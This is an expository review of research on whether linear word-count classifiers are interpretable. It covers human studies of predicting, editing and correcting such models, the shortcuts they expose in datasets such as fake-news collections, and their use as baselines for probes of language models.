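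The problem also appears in sentiment classification. In *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024) studied a logistic regression on single words in which *problems* predicted a favourable review, because people often write "no problems". In a study with 300 people, they tested several tools for explaining such words. One tool showed training examples that contained the word, which is the natural way to investigate a weight in a linear model. People who used it took significantly longer but didn't judge sentiment any more accurately.

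Language models can suggest, in plain English, why certain words are predictive. Qu, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?*, trained logistic regressions on the hotel reviews and picked 30 words that were among the strongest predictors in all ten training runs. They asked four language models, including GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, what language patterns might explain why these words were predictive. For *hotel*, *Chicago* and *millennium*, the suggestion was that invented reviews use generic terms and prominent place or brand names.

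A plausible reason can still be wrong, so Qu and colleagues tested whether the patterns helped to classify reviews. Including them in a prompt raised the language models' accuracy by 2 to 5 percentage points, to at most 69.6%. Haiku 4.5 got only 59.9% with patterns it had proposed from its general knowledge, without the word list. The words the linear model found were therefore useful for generating good hypotheses, even though people couldn't interpret the words themselves.

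The patterns also worked fairly well on reviews from outside Chicago. Qu and colleagues trained classifiers on the Chicago reviews and tested them on 480 reviews of hotels in Houston, New York and Los Angeles. They used another language model to measure how well each review fitted each pattern's description. Accuracy was 74.0% with words alone, 71.7% with patterns alone and 77.9% with both. City names were also among the strongest signs of invented reviews in the other cities. This supports the idea that the weight on *Chicago* reflects a general habit of naming the city, though it doesn't show where the habit comes from.

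The patterns seem to help people as well. Qu and colleagues report an earlier experiment with 220 people. Those who saw the patterns were significantly better at spotting invented reviews without a model's help than those who saw only the words. Qu and colleagues then interviewed eight people who had judged reviews with a predicted label and highlighted words, both with and without the patterns. All eight found the words alone confusing. With the patterns, most accepted the explanations that fitted their own ideas about lying and rejected the others. The interviews covered how people reasoned and did not measure whether the patterns helped anyone reject more of the wrong labels.

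These descriptions lack the exactness that made the linear model attractive. They are hypotheses about the reviews, while the classifier only adds up word weights. Someone who has learned that invented reviews name famous places might expect the classifier to count a mention of the Eiffel Tower towards "invented", but it ignores *Eiffel* and *tower* if neither word occurred in the training reviews.

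## Can people predict, change and correct a linear model?

People can predict the output of a linear model with two features, and they can improve a small word-count classifier when they can see its weights. For a full-sized word-count classifier, the only experiment that tested prediction found no detectable benefit from studying the weights, although people were better at changing the model's decisions while they could see them. In three of four experiments on apartment prices, people who saw a model's weights corrected its mistakes less than people who didn't.

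### Guessing the output

Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, gave 173 Mechanical Turk workers a 90-minute task with the hotel reviews. For each of 30 reviews, participants guessed whether a model would label it genuine or invented. They then had three minutes to edit the review until the label changed, and saw the model's confidence after each edit. They could reword the review, for example by replacing "My husband and I" with "We", but it had to describe the same experience of the hotel.

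Twenty of the reviews were for training. After guessing on each one, some groups saw words highlighted according to their weights. A test review without highlights followed every two training reviews, so that people had to rely on what they had learned.

One of the models was a logistic regression on the TF-IDF values of single words, with an accuracy of 87.8%. People who saw its weights guessed its output correctly 54.5% of the time, compared with 53.1% for people who didn't. After adjusting for which test reviews each person got, Arora and colleagues estimated the gain at 2.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −2.1 to 6.7.

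People could score this well without knowing anything about the model. Someone who ignores the model, judges 55% of the reviews correctly, and makes errors unrelated to the model's would match its output on about 54% of reviews (0.55 × 0.878 + 0.45 × 0.122).

This result is discouraging for a model that many people call interpretable, especially as participants could experiment with it. They made 7.5 edits per review on average, so each participant saw the model's output for about 225 different texts. But the highlights appeared only after each guess, so the experiment tested what people remembered about the weights. Lipton's definition of simulatability instead assumes that the person has the model's parameters.

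Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran a similar test on neural networks with 32 trained undergraduates. Their text model was an LSTM that classified single sentences from film reviews. Students saw 16 examples with the model's outputs, predicted its output on new sentences, studied the same 16 examples again with explanations, and repeated the predictions. The model got half the test sentences wrong, so a student who always gave the true label would score only 50%.

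Students' accuracy on text rose by 1.0 point, from about 63%, when they saw LIME's explanations, which listed five words and their weights. The margin of error was 9.6 points, so LIME could have helped or hurt considerably. On census records, where a different network predicted whether people earned more than $50,000, LIME raised accuracy by a statistically significant 11.3 points. These figures combine the test just described with another, in which students predicted how editing the input would change the output.

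People cannot always use a linear explanation to predict how a network will respond to changed words. The network rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as favourable. LIME's explanation gave five words weights below 0.04 and attributed almost all of the score to a constant of 0.91. Changing three of those words reversed the label, which nobody could have predicted from the explanation.

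People predict a linear model's output better when it has few features and they can see its weights. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked people to guess what price a linear regression would predict for New York apartments. The model had either two or eight features, and its weights were either shown or hidden. The two-feature model added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot to a constant. People who saw those numbers guessed the model's predictions more accurately than any other group.

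People who saw all eight weights guessed less accurately than any other group, including those who saw none. One confusing weight was the negative one on the total number of rooms, which offset the number of bedrooms and bathrooms, much as a suppressor word does. In interviews about another house-price task, in *Comparables XAI* (2026), less technical participants also struggled to understand the factors in a linear regression. If eight weights are too many for people to follow, the hundred or so used to classify one hotel review surely are too.

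### Changing a decision

A person can change a label by removing a few words that count towards it, but predicting the label requires knowing roughly what all the words add up to. Arora and colleagues added the editing task for this reason. Editing is closest to checking by prediction, but it tests only whether people can foresee which way the score will move. Qu and colleagues measured something similar in their study of words like *problems*, where an answer was correct if it matched the class a single word favoured in the classifier.

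For the logistic regression, the weights helped a great deal while people could see them:

| | Without weights | With weights in training |
|---|---|---|
| Training reviews whose label people changed | 8.2% | 36.7% |
| Test reviews whose label people changed | 15.0% | 16.0% |
| Average fall in confidence, training | 8.0 points | 21.3 points |
| Average fall in confidence, test | 5.9 points | 8.9 points |

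One would expect exact weights to produce the gain in training, but very little of it lasted. On the test reviews, the two groups changed almost the same share of labels. Arora and colleagues describe the larger fall in confidence as significant at the 5% level, but their estimate is 2.9 points with an interval from −0.2 to 6.0, which includes zero.

Confidence is also an awkward measure of how much people have learned, because logistic regression converts scores to probabilities along a curve. An edit that lowers the score by 1 reduces a confidence of 97% to 92%, but a confidence of 60% to 36%. In a questionnaire from *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (2024), two equal steps take the output of a purely additive model from 0.500 to 0.384 and then 0.267, and that of a logistic model from 0.500 to 0.353 and then 0.230. People who expect equal edits to have equal effects will misjudge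 a logistic model even if they know every weight.

### A linear student for BERT

Arora and colleagues also tested explanations of a fine-tuned BERT with an accuracy of 89.8%. Two groups saw explanations computed separately for each review, from LIME or integrated gradients, a method that adds up how sensitive the output is to each word as the input changes from a neutral starting point to the review's text. Two other groups saw the weights of a linear student, a classifier that the researchers trained on BERT's labels for about 13,700 additional hotel reviews from TripAdvisor.

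| What people saw in training | Labels changed in training | Labels changed in test | Outputs guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 15.0% | 12.4% | 57.1% |
| LIME | 14.4% | 7.7% | 56.4% |
| Integrated gradients | 23.6% | 13.6% | 56.6% |
| Student's weights as highlights | 32.2% | 21.3% | 60.5% |
| The same, plus a list of the student's top words | 40.6% | 31.6% | 55.7% |

The list contained the 20 words with the largest weights for each class. It had the clearest effect in the study, and the benefit lasted after the explanations were removed. The estimated gain in changed labels on the test reviews is 18.7 points, with an interval from 10.8 to 26.6. The interval for the student's highlights alone just includes zero.

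This is evidence in favour of explaining a complex model with a linear one. Rudin objected, in the case of COMPAS, that a second model can reproduce a black box's outputs while relying on different inputs. Here people edited words that had large weights in the student, and BERT's own output changed. That wouldn't have happened so often if BERT's output didn't depend on those words. The student's weights may also be easier for people to learn than LIME's, since they don't change from review to review.

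But the experiment doesn't show that the linear form helped. Only the student's group got a list of words for the whole model. Nobody tried giving people a list of the words that LIME most often highlighted, which might have worked as well. The group with the logistic regression didn't get a list, so the difference between 31.6% and 16.0% doesn't show that BERT with a student is easier to manipulate than a linear model with its own weights.

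The student may also copy BERT less closely than its 88.2% agreement on the downloaded reviews suggests. It learned from those same reviews, so agreement on new ones could be lower. High agreement would also be easier to reach if BERT had given most of the reviews the same label.

People who had the list still guessed BERT's output no better than people who had no explanation, and they failed to change the label in more than two thirds of the test reviews. They had learned some words that BERT responds to, which is useful for exploring a model or getting a fake review past it.

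### Noticing mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used their apartment study to test whether seeing how a model works helps people notice errors. They preregistered their hypotheses and recruited 3,800 people across four experiments. The two-feature and eight-feature models made the same rounded predictions for nearly all the apartments, so the groups differed only in what they saw of the model.

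The model overpriced apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms. One test case was an invented apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. Its two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to the predicted price, almost as much as its floor area did. Anyone who noticed the odd layout should have named a much lower price than the model did.

In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the weights stayed closer to the model's inflated price than those who didn't. The second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people who had no model made the best estimates. For ordinary apartments, people with any version of the model made better estimates than people without one, but worse than if they had copied its predictions. Those who saw the small open model followed it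 no more closely than those who saw the large hidden one.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons for the harm. One is information overload, where people busy with the weights overlook the strange layout. The other is anchoring, the tendency to stay near a number one already has in mind. People had to guess the model's prediction before estimating the real price. Those who saw the two weights guessed the prediction well and so started from a price that was far too high, while those who saw no weights often started from a lower number because they assumed the model would account for the strange layout.

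The third experiment changed the order. People estimated all the prices before they learned that there was a model, then revised their estimates after seeing its predictions. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the model as

|final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

so someone who goes from $1.0 million to $1.1 million when the model says $1.4 million scores 0.25. People moved about as far towards the small open model as towards the large hidden one, and openness no longer made them worse at correcting the errors.

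In the fourth experiment, participants did not have to guess the model's prediction, which removed that source of anchoring. Again, people who saw the model's weights corrected its errors less than people who did not. But this difference essentially disappeared when a message warned that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms.

This fits the overload account but doesn't prove it. The warning told everyone what was wrong, so it might have removed the difference even if the cause was something else, such as greater trust in a model that people felt they understood. The open model in this experiment also had only two features, so people may have been distracted rather than overloaded with information.

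In a more recent experiment, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) also found little benefit from showing people how a model worked. Those who were shown had an average error of 108.75, compared with 115.90 for those who weren't, and the difference was not significant. Letting people adjust the model's predictions mattered more. The average error was 100.0 for people who could adjust them freely and 128.3 for people who couldn't adjust them. The paper attributes this to people being more willing to use a model they can adjust.

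None of these studies used text. Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020) did in *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, but the advice came from a recurrent neural network. In their study, 480 people predicted what share of readers would find a Wikipedia comment toxic, choosing from four ranges. The researchers purposely included many comments that the network got wrong, so it was right on only 37.5% of the comments in the study, while unaided people were right on 54.4%. Unlike with the hotel reviews, people therefore couldn't improve just by following the model.

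| What people saw | Correct | Agreed with the network | Seconds per comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment only | 54.4% | 43.2% | 10.2 |
| Network's prediction | 52.5% | 53.5% | 11.9 |
| Prediction and the network's highlights | 52.4% | 53.3% | 10.0 |
| Prediction and keyword highlights | 51.8% | 53.1% | 9.9 |

Seeing the network's prediction made people more likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. No kind of highlighting helped them reject wrong predictions, but highlights did save time. When people saw the network's highlights without the prediction, they missed more toxicity (35.3% against 27.6%) and raised fewer false alarms (13.3% against 17.9%), perhaps because they paid less attention to words that weren't highlighted.

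The keyword highlights came from the weights of a logistic regression on word counts. They worked about as well as the network's own highlights, which Carton and colleagues take as a sign that simple methods may be good enough for highlighting. But these keywords didn't explain the network whose mistakes people had to find, and nobody saw the logistic regression's predictions. The experiment is good evidence that highlights don't help people notice a neural network's errors, but it provides little evidence about whether people could notice a linear model's errors.

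### Correcting the weights

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could see at once from their model's weights that it would overvalue extra bathrooms, and they designed the unusual apartments around this flaw. But they were looking for a flaw and had time to think about what each weight implied, while their participants had to price one apartment after another.

The most favourable experiment on text lets ordinary people change the weights directly. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) describes a program that looks like an email client and sorts messages with naive Bayes. A panel shows every word the classifier uses, with a bar for each topic. Users can add words, delete them, or drag a bar up or down. Arrows then show whether the classifier's confidence in each prediction has risen or fallen, and a grey background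 marks messages whose predicted topic has changed.

Naive Bayes makes this easy because each weight comes from counts. The share of a topic's words that a given word makes up is

(F + p) / (ΣF + Σp)

where F is the number of times the word occurs in that topic's training messages, p is an extra count that is normally 1, and the sums run over all the words in the model. Dragging a bar changes p. Suppose the model has ten words, which occur 40 times in total in each topic's messages, and *goalie* occurs once in the hockey messages and never in the baseball ones. Its shares are 2/50 and 1/50, so its weight towards hockey is log 2, or 0.69. If a user raises p for hockey to 9, the hockey share becomes 10/58 and the weight rises to 2.15. The other words' weights each shift by only 0.15, towards baseball.

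Kulesza and colleagues tested the program on 77 people with little or no programming experience. The classifier started with ten labelled messages about hockey and baseball and used the ten words that were most informative about the topic. Everyone had 30 minutes to make the classifier's predictions as accurate as possible. Forty people used the full program, and the other 37 used a version without explanations, in which they could only label more messages.

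Afterwards, people read 12 short messages on other topics and explained how the program would classify each one. The group with explanations scored 15.8 out of 24 and the other group 10.4, which is the reported 52% gain in understanding. Most of the gain came from "subtle" words, which affect the classifier but have no obvious link to the topic. The scores on these words were 6.8 and 2.8 out of 8. However, the group with explanations had a list of the important words during this test, much like the one in the program. Each message was also designed so that only one factor decided its label. The result shows that people can use a short word list to explain a simple decision, but not that they remembered the model or could have added up conflicting evidence.

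Neither group understood that the number of messages already in each folder also affects the prediction. The groups scored 1.8 and 0.6 out of 8 on this, although the program showed a chart of these numbers for every message.

The claim that people corrected the classifier "up to twice as efficiently" with explanations refers to improvement per action, not per minute. F1 rose by 0.34 percentage points per action with explanations and by 0.16 without. Both groups had 30 minutes, so their final scores are a better guide to speed. These were 0.85 with explanations and 0.77 without. People with explanations labelled 47 messages on average and made about 61 changes to words, while the others labelled 182 messages.

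The comparison limited the second group's classifier to ten words. When Kulesza and colleagues retrained both groups' classifiers on all the words in the messages people had labelled, ignoring any changes to the word list, the order reversed. The group that had only labelled messages, without seeing any weights, reached 0.94, the best result in the study. The group with explanations reached 0.87. Editing words was most valuable when there were few labels to learn from.

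This is still the best evidence here that people can correct a text classifier through its weights, but the conditions were favourable. Most people know which words relate to hockey, and participants were confident enough to delete seven of the ten original words on average. With hotel reviews, they would have little idea which words to delete. They were also improving a classifier trained on too little data, which is easier than finding one bad rule among thousands of weights.

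Retraining can also undo corrections to an SVM. In the toy example with *chicago*, *bathroom* and *location*, the weights are −1, ½ and ½. If someone deletes *bathroom* as a bad clue and the software retrains the model, *location* gets a weight of 1, and both training reviews keep their exact scores. In naive Bayes, the weight of *location* would hardly change. A person who wants to remove a rule from an SVM has to find all the words that contribute to it, or change the weight without retraining.

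*Editable XAI* (2026) applies the same idea to rules. In a first study, 14 participants built and edited a rule they could understand and agree with, while trying to make it more accurate. They then predicted the outputs of a model trained on their rules. Asking for predictions after editing improves on Kulesza and colleagues' design, because people can raise a model's accuracy without knowing how it will behave.

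### Weights in view

People benefited mostly when the weights were few and visible at the moment they needed them:

| Task | Weights people had to use | In view during the task? | Effect of showing them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict an apartment model's output | 2 | Yes | Better |
| Predict an apartment model's output | 8 | Yes | Worst of all groups |
| Predict a review classifier's output | One per word | No | No detectable gain |
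| Change a review classifier's decision | One per word | Yes | Much better |
| Change a review classifier's decision | One per word | No | Little or none |
| Notice an apartment model's error | 2 or 8 | Yes | Worse, unless people estimated first or got a warning |
| Correct a topic classifier | 10 at the start | Yes | Better when labels are scarce |

The pattern suggests that a linear classifier helps people more when they can look at its weights than when they have to remember them. That suits a developer looking for bad rules better than a moderator with ten seconds per comment. This is still a guess, because no single experiment varied both the number of weights and whether people could see them during the task.

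### Tests without people

Experiments like these are rare. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) searched 18,254 papers on explainable AI and found that 128 (0.7%) included any evaluation with people, though its keyword search could have missed some. According to *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), even the three studies that deliberately varied the correctness of explanations measured only how accurately people and models performed together. Their results can't separate understanding a model from trusting it.

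Some new designs test the kinds of checking separately. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) describes an experiment on bicycle rentals that uses a model trained on incomplete data. The experiment measures people's own forecasts, their knowledge of how the model behaves, and whether they can pick, from six options, where the model is most wrong. The researchers know the correct option because they can compare the model with one trained on all the data.

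Other researchers replace the people with language models, which are much cheaper. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses both people and language models, in a two-phase test modelled on Hase and Bansal's. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found a serious problem with relying on language models alone. They had four language models predict the outputs of neural text classifiers, with and without explanations. The classifiers had misclassified half of the texts.

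On several datasets, a language model given only the task and the names of the classes matched more than 70% of the classifier's outputs. The classifier was right on only half of the texts, so the language model must have shared at least 40% of its mistakes. Explanations helped three of the four language models only a little and didn't help the fourth. Poché and colleagues suspect that the language models mostly solve the original task and make little use of the explanation. On film reviews, the language models' answers matched the true label nearly every time, whatever the prompt contained.

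Hiding the class names behind labels such as "Class 1" prevents this, but when the names were hidden, the highest score went to a dummy explanation that revealed which class each label stood for and contained no information about how the classifier worked.

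## Can a word-count baseline reveal flaws in data and in stronger models?

A linear classifier on word counts is good at exposing flaws in a dataset. If it scores well on a task that word counts shouldn't be able to solve, such as telling true news from false, the labels can probably be predicted from something other than what the task is meant to test. The classifier is less useful for finding flaws in a neural network, which may rely on different patterns, including some that word counts can't represent.

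### The word "Posting"

In "Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues trained an SVM on single words to tell messages in an atheism discussion group from messages in a Christianity group. It classified 94% of the held-out messages correctly, but LIME's explanations listed words such as *Posting*, *Host* and *Re*, which come from the message headers and have nothing to do with religion. *Posting* occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were from the atheism group.

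This pattern can't be due to chance. In a training set of 1,000 messages split evenly between the groups, 220 would contain *Posting*. By chance, about 110 of those, give or take 15, would be in the atheism group, but the actual number would be 218. Selecting words with a statistical test would therefore keep *Posting* as well as *atheist*. Only someone who knows what a message header is can tell that *Posting* is useless elsewhere.

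The held-out messages had the same kind of headers as the training messages, so accuracy on them didn't reveal the problem. Ribeiro and colleagues collected 819 web pages about each belief and tested two versions of the SVM, one of them trained after someone had removed many of the suspicious words by hand:

| Classifier | Held-out messages | Web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
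| Suspicious words removed | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone who chose between the two classifiers by held-out accuracy would deploy the worse one. Ribeiro and colleagues asked Mechanical Turk workers which would do better in the real world, with 100 people in each condition. The workers saw explanations of both classifiers for six messages, with six words per message, and usually picked the right one. They were right more often when software selected the messages to cover many different important words.

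Other workers then improved the original classifier. Each saw ten messages with ten highlighted words apiece and marked words to delete. The software then retrained the SVM and showed new explanations to new workers, because retraining can shift a deleted word's weight onto words that occur with it. This went on for three rounds. When software chose the messages for coverage, three successive workers deleted about 200 words in under 11 minutes. Accuracy rose on the web pages, which none of the workers had seen.

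These are among the clearest results on people correcting a bad rule in a text classifier, but the SVM wasn't linear, so the workers saw LIME's estimates of each word's contribution. Exact contributions from a linear SVM would probably have worked as well, though the experiment didn't include one. The task was also easy to judge, since most people can see that *Host* is unrelated to belief in God.

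In a further experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a flawed image classifier, using 20 photos in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. Of 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning, 12 mentioned snow as a possible clue after seeing ten predictions, and 25 did so after seeing the explanations for them. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3.

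The religious messages come from the 20 discussion groups used in many of the earlier accuracy comparisons. Ribeiro and colleagues report that even without headers, their SVM relied on the names of frequent posters. *Henry*, which raised the space-group score in Arras and colleagues' SVM, is probably such a name. Some of the accuracy of both SVMs and neural networks on these groups may therefore come from recognising the writers.

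### From Chicago hotels to doctors

The hotel reviews have a similar weakness. Li, Ott and colleagues (2014), in *Towards a General Rule for Identifying Deceptive Opinion Spam*, trained a linear SVM on single words from the Chicago hotel reviews and tested it on reviews of other things:

| Test reviews | Accuracy | Precision, invented reviews | Recall, invented reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York hotels | 79.9% | 79.4% | 75.8% |
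| Chicago restaurants | 78.5% | 81.3% | 74.2% |
| Doctors | 55.0% | 53.7% | 72.5% |

Word-count models distinguish genuine from invented reviews of Chicago hotels with 86% to 88% accuracy. On reviews of doctors, the SVM did little better than guessing, and the figures imply that it labelled more than 60% of the genuine reviews as invented.

The weight on *Chicago* may be part of the problem, since the word doesn't help with reviews of New York hotels, but it can't be all of it, because the SVM did no better on reviews of Chicago restaurants. Li and colleagues point out that classifiers trained on hotel reviews also give high weights to words such as *hotel*, *rooms* and *Hilton*, which matter less in restaurant reviews.

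The errors that Qu and colleagues report fit the *Chicago* explanation better. On hotels in three other cities, their logistic regression missed about 40% of the fake reviews but wrongly flagged only about 12% of the genuine ones. One would expect this imbalance if a major sign of fake reviews had disappeared. A model that learned only about *Chicago* would not count three mentions of Houston as evidence that a review is fake.

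Li and colleagues also tested why Ott and colleagues' paid writers used few spatial words, such as *floor* and *bathroom*. The writers may have done so because they were lying, or only because they had never been to the hotels. Li and colleagues asked 14 hotel employees to each write ten glowing fake reviews of their own hotel and ten negative fake reviews of its biggest local competitor, for a total of 280. The employees included plenty of spatial detail in the reviews of their own hotels but little in those of their competitors. They were lying in both cases, and the main difference was how well they knew the hotel.

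The spatial words probably show whether the writer knows the place. A classifier that relies on them should detect fake reviews by paid strangers but miss those by a hotel manager. A word-based model distinguished the employees' fakes from the paid writers' fakes with 76% accuracy, although it may have relied partly on the writing styles of 14 individuals.

Results on suspected fakes from a real website are lower too. Kennedy and colleagues got 72.1% from an SVM on Yelp reviews, even after adding information about each reviewer's past behaviour. Their best neural network on Yelp reached 73.1%. The labels come from Yelp's own filter, which makes mistakes, so it isn't clear how much of the drop comes from more convincing fakes and how much from wrong labels.

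### What a high baseline score means

Only new data exposed the problems with *Posting* and *Chicago*. A baseline score can raise suspicion earlier, but only if someone has thought about what the task should require. News topics depend largely on vocabulary, so a linear SVM's score of 97.5% on Reuters stories is not suspicious. Vulgar messages contain vulgar words, so it is also unsurprising that word counts nearly match a transformer on the Polish safety labels in *Baszta*. Whether a news story is true usually depends on facts outside the text, so a high word-count score on detecting false stories is a reason for suspicion.

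A similar check comes from language inference, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* cites work by Gururangan and colleagues and by Poliak and colleagues in which models were given only the second sentence and still did much better than chance. The intended task is impossible without the first sentence, so the second must have contained clues to the label. For instance, people asked to write a contradiction might tend to use *not*.

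*What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* applies this reasoning to a popular collection of 44,898 real and fake news articles, on which published accuracies often exceed 99%. These are F1 scores for logistic regression:

| What the model learned from | F1 |
|---|---|
| The "subject" field alone, with no article text | 1.000 |
| Titles and articles as supplied | 0.994 |
| The same, without duplicates or the name *Reuters* | 0.981 |
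| As in the previous row, but with only 543 training articles | 0.933 |
| As in the third row, but without the 1,000 single words with the largest weights | 0.926 |

The first row has a perfect score because the real and fake articles share no subject labels. *Reuters* appears in 99.2% of the real articles and almost none of the fake ones, and 19.4% of the test articles are exact copies of training articles. Yet removing the duplicates and the name lowers the score by barely a point.

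The remaining signal is house style. All the real articles come from Reuters and all the fake ones from other outlets. Words like *said* and the names of weekdays count towards real, while *video*, *featured image* and *getty* count towards fake. A rule that identifies Reuters articles would make the same predictions on this collection as a rule that identifies true articles, so training on it cannot favour the second rule over the first.

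In the news collection, the word list helps diagnose the shortcut but hardly helps remove it. Deleting 1,000 words leaves most of the shortcut in place, because thousands of weaker words carry the same information. In the religion experiment, by contrast, deleting about 200 words made the classifier better on new texts.

The audit then tested the models on 1,267 short political statements that fact-checkers had rated. The linear models had an AUC of 0.54 to 0.56, where 0.5 is guessing, and were less accurate than a rule that calls every statement true. Length may explain part of this failure, since the statements average 18 words and the articles 415. A split by date would not have revealed the problem. The linear model trained on earlier articles and tested on later ones ranked fake above real almost as well as before, presumably because house style changes slowly.

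*Four Shades of Life Sciences* may have the same flaw. Its linear SVM reaches an F1 of 0.97 with a vocabulary of only 1,000 words, and the best neural network, a version of BERT pretrained on biomedical text, reaches 0.986. The dataset has 2,603 texts from 17 sources, and each of its four classes has its own sources. For example, scientific texts come from the PubMed Central archive, and disinformation comes from a few websites that experts have criticised. The word *says* counts heavily towards popular health writing. In a separate analysis, decision trees used *Delhi* and *India* to identify alternative science, because many of the homeopathy studies are Indian.

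The paper aims to detect disinformation by its style, so success with word counts is partly the intended result. The paper also balances the topics, and the neural network did as well on three new topics as on familiar ones. But the new articles came from the same sources. Nobody has yet shown that the style belongs to disinformation in general rather than to these particular websites, and the paper recommends testing on other sites.

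### Stronger models can fall further

One might hope that a neural network, which can represent more of a text's meaning, would ignore house style. In the news audit it relied on it more. The audit fine-tuned DistilBERT on the same articles as the linear model, then tested both on articles with subject labels absent from training. The main measure was average precision, which shows how well a model ranks fake articles above real ones and has a maximum of 1:

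| | Linear model | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Average precision, ordinary test | 0.9995 | 1.000 |
| Average precision, new subjects | 0.948 | 0.871 |
| F1, new subjects with the original share of fakes | 0.943 | 0.689 |

In five training runs, DistilBERT never reached the linear model's average precision on the new subjects. Its F1 was 0.9995 on held-out articles from the subjects it was trained on, so the usual check before deployment did not reveal this weakness.

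Bašić, Fuckner and Wiggers (2022), in *Explainable Misinformation Detection from Text*, found a similar pattern in a collection of articles labelled by the reliability of their outlets. When the same outlets appeared in training and testing, DistilBERT classified 91.3% of articles correctly and logistic regression 83.8%. On outlets absent from training, they classified 75.4% and 74.5% correctly, so DistilBERT's lead fell from 7.5 percentage points to 0.9.

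Both studies used one small transformer and labels that follow the source, and the news audit didn't tune its settings, so the result doesn't show a general weakness of transformers. Rammouz and colleagues' RoBERTa kept a large lead on Amazon reviews from new product categories, where the label is the reviewer's opinion. A more capable model seems to learn the best predictor of the label more thoroughly, even if that predictor is the publisher.

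### Checking probes of language models

Researchers now use word-count baselines to check claims about what goes on inside language models. A probe is a simple classifier that takes a network's internal numbers as input, instead of words. If a probe can predict from those numbers that an answer is sycophantic, the network may represent sycophancy, or the probe may be picking up phrases that a word-count classifier would also find in the text.

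*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) turns this into a rule. A probe counts as evidence of information inside the model only if

accuracy of the best probe − accuracy of the strongest baseline > 0

where the baselines are always guessing the commonest class and a logistic regression on the TF-IDF values of the prompt, with a few extra features such as its length.

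The gap between word counts and probes varies widely across three other papers from 2026. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, word counts do almost as well as probes. *From Encoding to Generation* probes for ten emotions and finds a moderate gap. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* transfers probes between language models and finds a large gap for sentiment, which it attributes to negation and sarcasm.

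| What the probe detects | Word counts | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy in Gemma 3 12B (AUC) | 0.91 to 0.97 | 0.01 to 0.03 higher |
| Sycophancy in Llama 3.1 8B (AUC) | 0.84 to 0.88 | 0.03 to 0.08 higher |
| Ten emotions (accuracy) | 54.6% | 63.6% |
| Sentiment (AUC) | 0.83 | 0.97 |

For emotions, guessing would give 10%, so word counts account for more than four fifths of the probe's improvement over chance.

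When a probe beats the baseline, the gap shows only that counting the words in the response isn't enough to match the probe. The sycophancy paper goes further and concludes that its probes capture some structure that isn't recoverable from the text. But a language model computes its internal numbers from text, so a better text classifier might recover the same information. The baseline was also given only the model's response, while the internal numbers can reflect the question too.

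A weak baseline also makes a probe look better. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, the word-count model for toxicity has an AUC of 0.836 with 500 labelled examples and 0.904 with about 5,000. A probe with an AUC of 0.88 would beat the first baseline but not the second.

### Shortcuts that the two models don't share

If a linear model learns a bad rule, a neural network trained on the same data may have learned it too, or may have learned a better one. A direct test is to change the word the rule depends on and see whether the network's output changes, as people did with BERT in Arora and colleagues' experiment.

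A network can also learn shortcuts that don't appear in a word list. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* mentions work by McCoy and colleagues in which apparently competent language inference models relied on superficial syntactic rules. Suppose a model answers "follows" whenever every word of the second sentence also occurs in the first. It would wrongly conclude from "The guest paid the clerk" that "The clerk paid the guest."

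A linear classifier that counts words in each sentence separately can't represent a rule based on which words the two sentences share. The weight of a word in the second sentence would have to depend on whether the word also appears in the first, but the classifier's weights are fixed. The baseline might therefore score near chance on a test that a network could pass by matching words, so a low baseline score is weak evidence that a test has no shortcuts.

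### Linear weights as a reference for explanations

Since a linear model's exact weights are known, some researchers use them to judge other explanations. Bašić and colleagues applied SHAP to their logistic regression, ranked words by the average size of their SHAP values over the dataset, and compared this ranking with the ranking by weight. The two top-50 lists shared only 18 features.

The weights showed that the model relied on particular outlets. By weight, *tass* ranked 3rd, *natural news* 9th, *breitbart* 30th and *cnn* 43rd. Of the outlet names in the top 50, only *tass* was also in SHAP's list. That list included many words like *in*, *it* and *the*, although *the* ranked 6,557th by weight. Bašić and colleagues concluded that SHAP may be unsuitable for text.

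But the two rankings measure different things. In a linear model, if one treats the words as independent, the SHAP value of a word in one text is

weight × (the word's value in this text − its average value)

Suppose an outlet's name has a weight of 4 and occurs in 1% of articles, with a value of 0.3. Its SHAP value is about 1.2 in those articles and close to zero in the rest, so the average size is about 0.02. The word *the* has a weight of only 0.5, but its value typically differs from its average by 0.1, so its SHAP values have an average size of 0.05. The outlet's name therefore ranks higher by weight and *the* ranks higher by average SHAP size, and both rankings can be correct.

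The formula also explains how the same word could be the top evidence for reliable news in one article and for unreliable news in another, a result that Bašić and colleagues call impossible. A word with a positive weight has a negative SHAP value in any article where it is rarer than average.

A shortcut that affects 1% of texts barely changes an average over all of them, so anyone looking for such shortcuts should also read the list of weights.

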